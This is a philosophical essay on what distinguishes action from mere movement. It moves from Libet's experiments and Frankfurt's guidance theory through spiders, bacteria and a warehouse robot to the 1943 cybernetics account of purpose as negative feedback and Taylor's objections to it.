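Some scientists have argued that consciousness does not start even deliberate movements. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement, specified in advance, whenever they felt the wish or urge to make it. The participants also read a dial to report when they had first become conscious of intending to move (Ringmar 2017). Libet recorded electrical activity in their brains, looking for the readiness potential, a change already known to precede intentional movements. On average it began about 350 milliseconds before the time participants reported. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate their movements and do not have free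 will in the sense they usually suppose.

Alfred Mele and many other philosophers reply that this does not follow, even if the measurements are correct. The early brain activity may be an urge, or preparation that makes a decision more likely, rather than a decision to move. The person may decide later, at about the time she becomes aware of deciding. In that case the conscious intention could still cause the movement.

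Other critics point out that Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas most everyday decisions depend on reasons. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues developed this criticism into a model in which brain activity fluctuates at random and, when nothing else favours a particular moment, a person moves when the activity crosses a threshold. They tested the model successfully, which supports the view that Libet's result does not extend to decisions that people make for reasons. Later experiments addressed some complaints about Libet's methods, but few philosophers now accept his broad conclusions.

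Libet's experiment has a fairly narrow bearing on whether action requires consciousness. If Libet was right, his participants still made the movements, and it would be strange to say that their hands moved as if in a spasm. An action could therefore begin before the agent is conscious of intending it, and would not require a conscious intention to start it. If Mele is right, the experiment does not rule out this requirement, but it does not support it either, since conscious intentions may cause some actions without being necessary for all of them. In either case, the participants were awake, understood the instructions and had agreed to move at some point, so their results cannot show whether something that is never conscious could act.

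### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

A person can be aware of what she is doing without being aware of why it makes sense. In one of Butterfill's examples, someone sees that the last bus is about to leave and runs, but misses it by a wide margin. She may have felt only dismay at the thought of missing it, and be unable to say whether she ran because she thought she could reach it in time or because the driver might see her and wait. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective". They occur because they are in fact reasonable ways of achieving the agent's purpose, whereas actions done for reasons occur partly because the agent *finds* them reasonable.

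To show that this is a difference in kind, Butterfill compares two theories of what makes a consideration someone's reason. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason might be that Sarah likes lilies, or that she likes being given flowers of any sort. Davidson and others hold that Ashwin's state of mind determines which it is. Ruth Millikan holds that the function of the purchase does. In a simplified version of her view, buying lilies has cheered people up in the past because they liked lilies, and this success helps explain why Ashwin is buying them now. Sarah's liking lilies is then a condition for the purchase to work in the normal way, which makes it his reason whether or not he thinks about reasons. Butterfill argues that each theory is correct about one kind of action, though philosophers usually treat the two as rivals.

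Butterfill's evidence for the unreflective kind comes from an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which he describes in simplified form. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then made it ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and kept it away from the solution until it recovered. The rat then pressed the lever as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. It should have pressed less if its pressing depended only on an association between the lever and an outcome it now disliked. When some solution arrived, the rat avoided it and stopped pressing. According to Butterfill, the rat still wanted the sugar until it discovered its aversion. It acted for a purpose, although rats are unlikely to think about reasons as reasons.

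Blind habit might also explain why the rat initially kept pressing the lever. The abrupt change after it met the solution again is better evidence of a purpose. Butterfill accepts that someone may yet explain the behaviour by associations. Even then, he argues, the standard test for purposive behaviour does not require reflection. It requires the agent to have a goal that could lead to any of several actions and that normally leads to the most appropriate one.

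Awareness of reasons does matter in other cases. Tom wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He is irrational because he goes against considerations he himself recognises. He isn't simply in a frenzy, since he has a purpose, and he isn't mistaken about how to achieve it. Butterfill argues that the manoeuvre's function cannot explain this irrationality. A follower of Millikan might reply that showing off has worked often enough to have a function, and that here it failed, but this reply leaves out Tom's knowledge that bad driving wouldn't impress Ayesha.

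Butterfill's argument shows that purposive action does not require awareness of reasons, but not that it can occur without any experience, since the rat presumably tasted the sugar and felt ill. Being aware of a reason also may not always involve a feeling.

### If a machine is not conscious

A machine that is never conscious fails any requirement that the agent be aware of each action, but so do the sleepwalker and the woman moving her tongue, who still seem to act. To exclude only the machine, a critic has to require instead that the mover be a being that is sometimes conscious, and the human cases don't directly support that requirement. The critic could argue that only a being with experiences can have a point of view, and that a thing without one has only the purposes that people give it. This argument is serious, but it makes consciousness matter because of its supposed connection with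 having purposes, and the critic has to establish that connection separately.

Some of Steward's doubts about machine agency do not depend on consciousness. She considers the view that agents must have the power to settle some of what happens, so that their movements did not have to occur exactly how and when they did. If a self-driving car's program and surroundings completely determine what it does, the car has nothing left to settle. On this view, giving the car experiences would not make it an agent unless it also gained that power.

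A machine's lack of consciousness does not by itself show that it does not act. If being aware of a reason requires experience, the machine might be unable to act for reasons. It would be unable to act at all only if having a goal also requires experience, which is much less obvious than the claim that thermostats feel nothing.

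## Guided movement without intention: spiders, pupils and bacteria

If cats, spiders and absent-minded people sometimes act without intending anything, something other than intention must separate what they do from what happens to them. Harry Frankfurt (1978) proposed in *The Problem of Action* that the difference is whether the agent guides the movement as it happens. On his view, such guidance requires neither planning nor reflection.

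### Causes that come too early

Frankfurt argued against the standard theory, under which earlier events can make one movement an action and another not, even if the two are exactly alike while they last. If the right mental states set an arm moving, the movement counts as an action under this theory even if the agent loses all control as soon as it begins.

Carter reconstructs the reasoning as an argument about what an action consists of. In outline, it runs:

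1. Whatever makes a movement an action must be present while the action is going on.
2. The causes that precede a movement are not present while it is going on.
3. Therefore, the causes that precede a movement cannot make it an action.

What is present is the bodily movement and the agent's guidance of it, and for Frankfurt an action consists of these two together.

A defender of the standard theory can reject the first premise, because a thing's history can settle what it is. A patch of red skin, for example, is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could have produced an identical patch. Frankfurt needs a reason to think that actions are different, and the possibility of losing control partway provides one. Suppose a woman starts to raise her arm to greet a friend, and halfway up a spasm takes over and lifts it the rest of the way. The movement began as an ordinary greeting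 does, but she performed only the first half of it. Some causal theorists reply that an intention must sustain the movement as well as start it. They then agree with Frankfurt that control during the movement matters, but disagree about whether an intention has to provide it.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that control also explains why philosophers find deviant causes troubling. Anyone who denies that Davidson's climber let go intentionally on the grounds that he had no control over his hands is already treating control as necessary. Di Nucci admits that this does not refute the standard theory, because its defenders may still explain control in terms of causes.

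### The coasting driver

Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and if whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. A stream that flows round a rock seems to fail the second condition, because the slope that drives the water against the rock also drives it round. A walker who trips on a stone and recovers meets both conditions, because the stone explains only her stumble and her sense of balance explains the recovery. In such cases an independent mechanism guides the behaviour and is able to correct its course when something interferes.

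Guiding a movement does not require correcting it. In Frankfurt's example, a car coasts downhill under gravity alone, and the driver never intervenes because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car still moves under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. If he had fallen asleep, the car might have followed the same path with nobody guiding it. An investigator could not tell the two descents apart from a film of them, and would have to put an obstacle in the road or look at the driver.

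This feature keeps the account from being circular. If guiding a movement were something the agent did, Frankfurt would be explaining one action by another. Di Nucci therefore describes guidance as a passive form of control, an ability the agent can have without using it. He suggests that the ability might consist of dispositions, which a thing can have without showing them, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. Dispositions are compatible with determinism. On this version, a machine could therefore guide its movements even if its program and surroundings completely determined them, and Steward's doubt about the self-driving car would not apply.

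Frankfurt objected that causal theories look for the mark of action outside the movement. In *The Guidance Theory of Action*, Asma (2021) argues that his own account does the same, since a guiding mechanism that is only on standby is also outside the movement. This is a fair point, but it doesn't seriously weaken Frankfurt's account, because the mechanism has to be in place for as long as the movement lasts, whereas a prior cause can disappear as soon as the movement begins.

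### The argument from spiders

Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings tied to them. The legs may move in the same pattern, but only in the first case does the spider move them. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstructs the argument that he based on such cases:

1. There is a contrast between what spiders do and what merely happens to them.
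2. The contrast in human lives is the same.
3. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate about what to do.
4. Therefore, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. Therefore, intention cannot explain the contrast in people.

The claim that spiders have no intentions is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the lecture assured students that no amount of research would produce a convincing argument that spiders have intentions. The lecture notes now quote this remark and mark it with an "oops!". The experiments on *Portia*, a hunting spider that chooses its route before it sets off, show why the remark was rash. Frankfurt's argument needs an animal that clearly acts and clearly has no intentions. He could switch to an animal that plans less, such as an ant walking back to its nest, but the simpler the animal, the easier it is for a critic to doubt that it acts at all.

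The lecture suggests that a better target is Frankfurt's claim that the two contrasts are the same. He supports it by describing both in the same words, as separating purposive behaviour that we can attribute to a creature as agent from cases where we cannot. A critic can reply that these words cover two different things, and that human action involves reasons. But if a puppeteer raised a sleeper's arm with strings, the sleeper would lack control over the movement, just as the spider does when strings move its legs. Reasons may explain what is special about much of what people do, but they do not seem necessary to explain what is missing in the puppeteer's case.

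### Stopping a movement and keeping it on course

Asma's main counterexample is a physiotherapist who moves a patient's arm up and down, holding it loosely enough that the patient could stop it if necessary. If a movement is an action whenever the person is able and ready to intervene, then the patient is moving his arm, but in fact the physiotherapist is moving it.

Asma argues that the conditions later writers have added do not solve this problem. Jing Zhu suggests that the agent must also have an intention, although the intention need not cause the movement. But the patient may intend his arm to go up and down while the physiotherapist moves it. In earlier work, Di Nucci proposed that the agent must be someone we could reasonably expect to know, or find out, what he is doing, but the patient does know that his arm is going up and down.

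Di Nucci's condition also goes wrong in a case that Asma takes from Kevin Falvey. A man who dislikes Darjeeling means to make Irish Breakfast tea but spoons Darjeeling into the pot from a clearly labelled tin. He could stop, and we could expect him to notice the label, so Di Nucci's conditions imply that he is making Darjeeling intentionally, when he is making it by mistake.

A more promising addition, based on work by Elisabeth Pacherie, requires the person's own motor processes to produce the movement, which excludes the patient. Asma objects that scientists introduce motor processes to explain how people act, so these processes cannot be what makes a movement an action. This objection is weaker than the others. Chemists introduced molecules to explain how water behaves, yet being made of certain molecules turned out to be what makes something water.

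Asma prefers Anscombe's approach, which starts from the agent's answer to the question "Why?". That may work for people, but it leaves out the spider. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler points out that sharks and ants give no reasons, and argues that an account of agency should cover every kind of agent.

Frankfurt's definition suggests another reply to the physiotherapist case. Guiding a movement means being ready to correct it if it goes off course. The coasting driver would steer back if the car drifted off the road. The patient can stop his arm, but he isn't guiding it, because it would drop if the physiotherapist's grip slipped. A cooperative patient who was ready to take over the exercise is harder to exclude. To exclude him, a guidance theorist probably has to accept that the system that would correct a movement must also produce it. On this stricter view, the driver does not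 make the car roll, because gravity moves it, though letting it roll is still something he does.

The difference between stopping a movement and keeping it on course also affects a conflict within Frankfurt's work. In 1969 he imagined a man who does something by his own choice while a hidden intervener stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. The man is responsible for what he does, although he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that this example works only if the guidance account of action is wrong. The intervener does deprive the man of the power to hold back. But the man can still correct a stumble along the way, so he keeps the power that Frankfurt's definition mentions. An operator who could take over a robot's steering at any moment is rather like the intervener. As long as the operator does nothing, the robot can still correct its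 own course.

A person's ability to stop a movement is still useful evidence that the person is guiding it. People can stop idly moving their tongue just by deciding to, but they can't stop an anarchic hand or widening pupils that way.

### Whose guidance is it?

When a person's pupils widen in the dark, the movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense because a mechanism guides it. But widening her pupils is not something she does, Frankfurt explains, because she cannot be identified with that mechanism. Action is therefore purposive movement that the agent guides.

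It is unclear what makes guidance the agent's own. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* observes that the structure of a web guides a spider, roads guide a driver, and the pedals of a motorised exercise bike guide the legs of a person strapped to it. These guides are easy to exclude because they are outside the body. Mechanisms inside the body are harder to classify. The nerve circuits that control a spider's legs when it walks are no less mechanical than those that control a pupil. It would be circular to say that their guidance belongs to the spider because the spider acts by means of them.

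Burge (2009) argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* that action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour rather than purely from a subsystem. Burge starts from examples that seem active in any creature, such as eating, swimming and mating. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs, turns its whole body so that its gullet faces its food. Burge counts this as part of eating, which is something the paramecium does, whereas the passage of proteins through its outer membrane is only a process in one of its parts. Some behaviour belongs to the whole organism but is still passive. When a person shivers or sneezes, Burge holds that a peripheral system is operating without the usual coordination from the centre.

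Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, tries to work out what "central" could mean biologically. In large animals, Burge associates it roughly with control by the central nervous system. But the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing, so these would all count as actions. Restricting the centre to the parts of the brain that plan and perceive would exclude shivering, but it would also make action depend on mental representations. Burge wanted to avoid that dependence, and a paramecium presumably has no such representations.

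The paramecium raises a further problem because it has no nervous system. Sensors and electrical gates in its membrane do much of the steering. The nucleus, the obvious candidate for a control centre, helps to regulate nearly everything in the cell but does not steer it from moment to moment. Pollon concludes that control in a single cell is diffuse. But if any coordination among the cell's parts is enough for action, digestion is an action too.

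Burge has a partial reply. He says that anatomy is only sometimes a guide, and that an amoeba's eating is itself a reason to call its behaviour active. Pollon objects that no biological discovery could then count against Burge's account. The objection is strong because Burge's examples, though plausible, do not tell us how to classify the movements we are unsure about, which are the ones we need an account for.

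### Executive control and aims of one's own

Buehler starts with creatures whose central control has been studied by psychologists. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from place to place. When a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view, its attention shifts there passively. Psychologists attribute the passive shift to a system that responds reflexively to conspicuous stimuli. Buehler argues that the guided shifts depend on a central executive system, which coordinates information from the senses, memory and other capacities. This system can switch between tasks, keep relevant information in memory, and suppress distractions and habitual responses.

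Executive control makes it fairly clear what it means for guidance to belong to the whole animal. The executive system selects which of the animal's capacities will contribute to a task and holds back the rest. A computation that sets the angle of one finger is only a state of the motor system, even if it represents a goal. Executive control may also help explain the case of the woman who idly moves her tongue. Her executive system is occupied by her thoughts, but it seems ready to suppress the movement once she notices it, much as the coasting driver is ready to steer.

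Buehler's evidence comes from primates, mostly from research on visual attention. He is confident that a jumping spider guides its legs when it walks towards prey, but not when they contract on contact with a poison. To cover such cases, he conjectures that every agent has some central structure that unifies its capacities, and that this structure need not be executive or even psychological. The conjecture is reasonable for a spider, which has a brain, but Pollon's problem arises again for a paramecium.

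In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley proposes that action is movement that the mover controls, in the demanding sense that the movement must count as a success by the mover's own standard. An intention can set this standard, but so can a desire or a representation in the motor system. According to Kelley, paramecia and hydras do not qualify because their biological needs set the standard, rather than the organisms themselves. She defends this as an account of one important kind of action, which she calls reflexive, although she believes that all genuine action is of this kind.

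Kelley also questions whether guidance during the movement is necessary. A leopard adjusts its attack from start to finish, whereas a frog's tongue strike is what she calls "point-and-shoot". The frog still seems to have caught the fly. Frankfurt could answer that the strike ends a longer movement, which includes turning to face the fly and taking aim, and that the frog guides this movement as a whole. This is plausible for the frog, but whether a movement counts as guided then depends on where we say it begins.

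| | Walking spider | Widening pupil | Swimming paramecium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | Action: the whole animal coordinates its legs | Not an action: only a part of the body is at work | Action: the whole cell swims |
| Buehler | Action, probably because a central structure coordinates the spider's capacities | Not an action: a local mechanism controls it | Unclear: the cell may have no central structure |
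| Kelley | Action, if the spider represents an aim | Not an action: the person's aims do not control it | Not an action: the cell sets no standard for itself |

Each of these accounts was meant to exclude movements like the pupil's, so their agreement about the pupil is not strong evidence for any of them. The paramecium is more informative. Burge and Kelley may agree about every fact of how it swims and still disagree about whether it acts, because they disagree about whether an agent must set its own aims. Closer study of the cell's steering would not settle that.

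### Bacteria

Bacteria are simpler still. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* swims briefly in a straight line, tumbles, and then swims off in a random direction. When the concentration of food has been rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the food without aiming at it. If a current knocks it off course, the concentration falls and it soon tumbles again. The bacterium therefore appears to satisfy Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour. The whole cell moves, whereas in the case of the pupil only one part of the body does.

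Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria are agents but do not think. He says philosophers have assumed that agency requires cognition, which forces them to treat a bacterium as either a mere automaton or a creature with a full-blown mind. He rejects both options because bacteria adapt too well to their circumstances to be mere machines, but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have. Fulda defines agency as an organism's overall capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for behaviour in its surroundings. This capacity comes in degrees, from bacteria to people.

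A sceptic can reply that chemistry explains how the bacterium swims and natural selection explains why it swims that way, so calling it an agent adds nothing. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, accepts that the term needs justifying. He requires an account of agency to show where agency fits among the causes of what happens, and that biological explanations cannot do without it. An account probably cannot meet the second requirement for a single bacterium following a single chemical. The case for agency is stronger when one movement has to serve several needs at once.

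Pollon builds his own account on movements of that kind. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* swims in response to light, and the water flea *Daphnia* travels up and down through the water each day. Pollon argues that such organisms use several kinds of sensory information to move towards the best overall place, trading one need against another, whereas philosophers often assume that they have a separate fixed response to each feature of their surroundings. He calls this movement towards the best overall place utopic behaviour and proposes it as the basic biological form of agency.

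On this proposal, a movement belongs to the whole organism if it reflects a balance among the organism's different needs, so there is no need to find a central organ. The pupil's movement does not qualify because the pupil does not travel in search of such a balance. But the proposal covers only movement from place to place, and Pollon considers the worry that he added this restriction just to get the right results. It also fits the raised arm rather badly, since a person can wave to a friend without going anywhere.

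### A robot that crosses a room

A four-legged robot that carries parcels across a warehouse might have a small controller in each joint to hold it at the required angle. A planning program combines information from the cameras, balance sensors and battery to choose a route and direct the joints. If someone pushes the robot lightly, the controllers in its ankles resist the push, much as the pupil widens when light fades. If someone blocks the aisle, the planner stops the legs, compares other routes and sends the robot along one of them. A worker can also pick the robot up and carry it, or steer it by remote control, as the boy moves the spider with strings.

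The robot therefore has counterparts to all the contrasts that Frankfurt drew for the spider. These contrasts go beyond the difference between a clock that runs normally and one whose hands a child pushes, because an ordinary clock corrects nothing. The robot as a whole, rather than just one of its parts, can also guide its movement. Its planner coordinates its other capacities and can suppress them, which is roughly what Buehler requires of a central structure. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it has hardly any separate capacities to coordinate, so Burge's and Buehler's accounts give us a reason to treat it differently from the robot.

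Frankfurt defines guidance without mentioning life, consciousness or what a thing is made of. These accounts exclude artefacts only by adding a further requirement. Burge writes of organisms and their biological needs, and a robot has no such needs unless keeping its battery charged counts as one. Kelley requires a standard that the mover sets for itself, and a critic will say that the warehouse's owners set the robot's standard. Fulda contrasts bacteria with mere machines because bacteria are adaptive, so his contrast would not exclude an adaptive machine. Burge's and Kelley's requirements concern whose goal the robot's movement serves, so they do not count against the claim that the robot guides it.

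Wong warns against chauvinism about architecture, the assumption that any agent must be organised like the agents we already know. A central nervous system is one way to coordinate a body. Unless there is a principled reason why a more distributed arrangement could not support agency, lacking a central system does not show that a machine cannot act.

Distributed machines make it harder to say what the whole system is. A spider's body has a fairly clear boundary, but the warehouse robot's planner might run on a computer in another city. If the robot is only the machine on the warehouse floor, its guidance comes from outside, as it does for the spider on strings. If the robot includes the distant computer, it guides itself. The same computer might also direct forty other robots, in which case it is not obvious whether there are forty-one agents or one.

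## Purpose as feedback: thermostats, torpedoes and their critics

The controllers in the warehouse robot's ankles measure how far each joint is from its target angle and act to reduce the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback. Thirty-five years before Frankfurt wrote about guidance, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow used negative feedback to explain purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they argued that one analysis of purposeful behaviour fits machines, animals and people.

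In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach its target, so the device had to predict from an aircraft's track where it would be when the shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

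### Classifying behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. They compare what goes into the object with what comes out, and ignore how it works inside. This lets them put a torpedo and a cat in the same class, even though the two are made of different materials.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behavior into active and passive by whether the object supplies the energy for it, so a wound clock is active and a thrown stone is passive. A bird soaring on a rising current also counts as passive, because it only controls external energy, yet soaring seems to be something the bird does. Whether a thing supplies its own energy is therefore a poor guide to whether it acts.

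They then divide active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" in time or space with some other object or event, as when a torpedo meets a ship.

The words "may be interpreted" seem to allow anyone to find a purpose anywhere. The paper concedes that they are vague and defends them by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, but not which muscles will contract or in what order. On this view, the purpose of such an act is a physiological fact and does not depend on an onlooker's interpretation. This defence works for people, who are aware of choosing, but it does not show that "purpose" means the same thing when applied to a torpedo, an objection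 critics later raised.

Purposeful behaviour involves feedback when signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to adjust to anything it sees once the strike has begun. The 1943 paper counts the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests reconciling the two claims by holding that a signal from the goal has to start any purposeful behaviour, but further signals keep correcting it only in some cases. The 1943 paper uses "teleological", an old term for explanation by purposes, only for behaviour under continuing correction.

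Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba simply follows the source that attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in managing even higher orders of prediction.

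On this classification, a thermostat belongs with the amoeba, and a torpedo that steers ahead of a moving ship belongs with the cat.

### Why a torpedo has a purpose and a clock does not

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. Some machines, such as roulette wheels, are built to produce outcomes without a purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement is not directed at any final condition, and its hands keep moving after they reach twelve. People use guns to hit targets, but hitting a target is not part of how a gun works, since it fires equally well at random.

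By contrast, the paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. This means that the torpedo's behaviour is directed at something whatever its users have in mind, not that the torpedo chose its target. If a crew launches the torpedo only to test the engine and a ship happens to pass, the torpedo will turn towards the ship, whereas a bullet fired idly out to sea will not turn towards anything.

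The difference between the two weapons does not depend on what their users want, since the same people may use both for the same purpose. It is easy to test by moving the target after firing. Whether there is feedback also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A gun alone corrects nothing, but a gunner who watches where the shells fall and adjusts the aim forms a feedback loop with it.

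### The arithmetic of correction

Explanations by purpose had a bad reputation because they seemed to let the future cause the present, as if water flowed into a tank because the tank would later be full. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, uses a toilet tank to show why feedback avoids this problem. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float, which closes the valve. The valve's opening helps cause its closing, and every cause comes before its effect.

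A numerical example shows how such a loop can succeed or fail. Suppose a device can heat or cool a room. Every ten minutes it measures the temperature and then moves it by a fraction *k* of its distance from a goal of 20 degrees:

*next temperature = present temperature + k × (20 − present temperature)*

An ordinary thermostat is cruder, because it only switches the heating on or off, but it also responds to the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature.

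If the room starts at 12 degrees, it is 8 degrees too cold. With *k* = 0.5, the device adds 4 degrees, then 2, then 1, so the room goes to 16, 18 and 19. With *k* = 2.5, the device adds 20 degrees and the room goes to 32. It is now 12 degrees too warm, so the device removes 30 degrees and the room drops to 2. The device then adds 45 degrees and the room goes to 47.

| Measurement | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 | *k* = −0.5 |
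|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After 10 minutes | 16 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| After 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| After 30 minutes | 19 | 21 | 47 | −7 |

Each step multiplies the distance from the goal by 1 − *k*. When *k* is 0.5, the distance halves every time. When *k* is 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, so the temperature lands on the other side of 20 and 1.5 times as far away. The room settles at 20 for any *k* between 0 and 2, although above 1 it overshoots on the way. At exactly 2 it swings between 12 and 28 for ever. A negative *k* gives positive feedback, which adds to the error, so the room gets colder.

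With *k* = 2.5, every correction is in the right direction but far too large. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light. If the machine overshoots badly, the light turns it back even more strongly, so it overshoots again by a wider margin. The swings grow until it misses the light altogether. In their terms, the feedback has too little damping and becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

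They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But if a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water from the table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison explains why the patient's hand swings this way and why the disorder appears when he tries to do something. But it is still an analogy, and the similar swings may come from quite different mechanisms.

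A glass of milk can go through the same temperatures as the device, but nobody would say that the milk has a goal. If someone moves it from a larder at 12 degrees to a room at 20, it may warm to 16, 18 and 19 at equal intervals, because it warms more slowly as it approaches room temperature.

To distinguish the two, one has to interfere with them. Later philosophers described two signs of directedness, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances within some range. The milk is plastic, since it would also reach 20 degrees from 28. It is also somewhat persistent, because it cools again if someone warms it. But if the room cools to 10 degrees, the milk does too, whereas the device works harder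 to keep the room warm.

Suppose the room loses one degree through an open window between measurements. With *k* = 0.5, the room settles at 18, where the device's one-degree correction exactly offsets the loss. An observer who saw only this case might conclude that the goal was 18. If the window were wider and the room lost two degrees, it would settle at 16. From several such trials, the observer could work out that each correction is proportional to the distance from 20. Experiments can therefore show what a system is directed at even when it never gets there.

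If nothing interferes, the formula also determines every later temperature from the first. The paper accepts this consequence and holds that purposeful behaviour is compatible with determinism.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) brought the paper wider attention. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published a criticism of the paper by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

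Some of the criticism concerned definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that even a perfectly still object "behaves", as *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* uses the word, if other things move around it. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". Nahas reports the more damaging example of a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. The clock has reached a final condition that stands in a definite relation in time to another event, so all its earlier ticking seems to count as purposeful. A roulette wheel weighted on one side raises the same difficulty.

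The charge behind these examples was that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run may end with a collision, an explosion and a sinking ship, or with an empty fuel tank at the bottom of the sea. Each of these is a final condition, and perhaps we call the sinking the goal only because we know what torpedoes are for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, they asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. Nahas quotes them as insisting that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without speculation about the structure of whatever performs it. They also denied that a machine's goal is simply what its designer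 intended. In an example Tugby takes from their reply, a weapon turns out to be organised in a way that kills innocent people, which its designer never wanted.

The torpedo is a better example than the car. If it circles back and chases the submarine that launched it, it is certainly following the submarine, although nobody wants this to happen. The car example partly assumes what it is meant to show, since Rosenblueth and Wiener say at the start that the car's purpose is to run the man down. We could ask a human driver about this purpose, but if the car has no driver, we have only its movements to go on, and these might fit the purpose of staying close to the man equally well.

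To deal with the roulette wheel, Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded in their reply that some passive behaviour is purposeful, including the movement of the weighted wheel and of a compass needle. If so, purpose is so common that we learn very little by finding it in a torpedo.

They could have answered more simply by falling back on feedback. The clock receives no signal from midnight, and if someone moves its hands forward an hour, it does not slow down to stop on time. The clock that breaks down is a counterexample to the definition of purpose as reaching a final condition, but not to the idea that negative feedback directs behaviour at a goal.

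In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that the reply had removed some of his difficulties and that he should have said what he thought purpose was. On his account, a thing behaves purposefully when it desires a goal and behaves in a way that it believes will bring the goal about. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly. In this sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor added that an agent does not have to watch its own behaviour to find out its purpose, which recalls Anscombe's point about the man at the pump.

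This account resembles Davidson's later idea of a primary reason, and it works well for the person who raises a glass. It also means that a torpedo without beliefs or desires has no purpose, however reliably it follows ships. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* offers some support by suggesting that the everyday idea of being directed at a goal is closely connected with belief and desire.

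The philosopher Jonathan Bennett places the theory of belief and desire within a broader theory of goals. We credit apes with beliefs because of how they behave, so we first need to know what kind of behaviour could show that a creature believes or wants something. As we move from people and apes to simpler animals, the concepts of belief and desire apply less and less strongly, until only weaker counterparts remain. If Bennett is right, Taylor defined the simpler notion of a goal in terms of the more complicated notions of belief and desire. Bennett's order seems preferable, because it lets us describe a bacterium's movement towards food without first deciding whether bacteria have desires.

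Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that critics such as Taylor had mostly objected to treating systems as black boxes and to the word "teleological". Both sides accepted the idea of feedback more or less intuitively, which left a serious gap. An observer who may not look inside a system can discover that it resists disturbance, but may find it hard to tell which mechanism is responsible.

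### An empty mousehole and a bowl of cream

Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties with a single example, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole that has no mouse in it. The 1943 definition requires a relation to some other object, and its account of feedback requires signals from the goal. There is no mouse to stand in that relation or send those signals, yet the cat is plainly waiting for one. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already seen the problem in 1918. As Nahas recounts, Perry pointed out that an organism can hunt for a pin when there is none to find.

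This difficulty is less serious for the device that heats a room. Its goal is a temperature, and the formula contains the number 20 whether or not the room ever reaches it. Even the device with *k* = 2.5, which never settles, always corrects toward 20. But many goals are objects rather than values, and a torpedo may search for a ship when there is none to find.

An obvious repair is to say that the cat *would* chase a mouse if one appeared. Scheffler's other difficulty is that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream. Its crouching is consistent with either outcome, so the repair does not explain why its goal is a mouse rather than cream.

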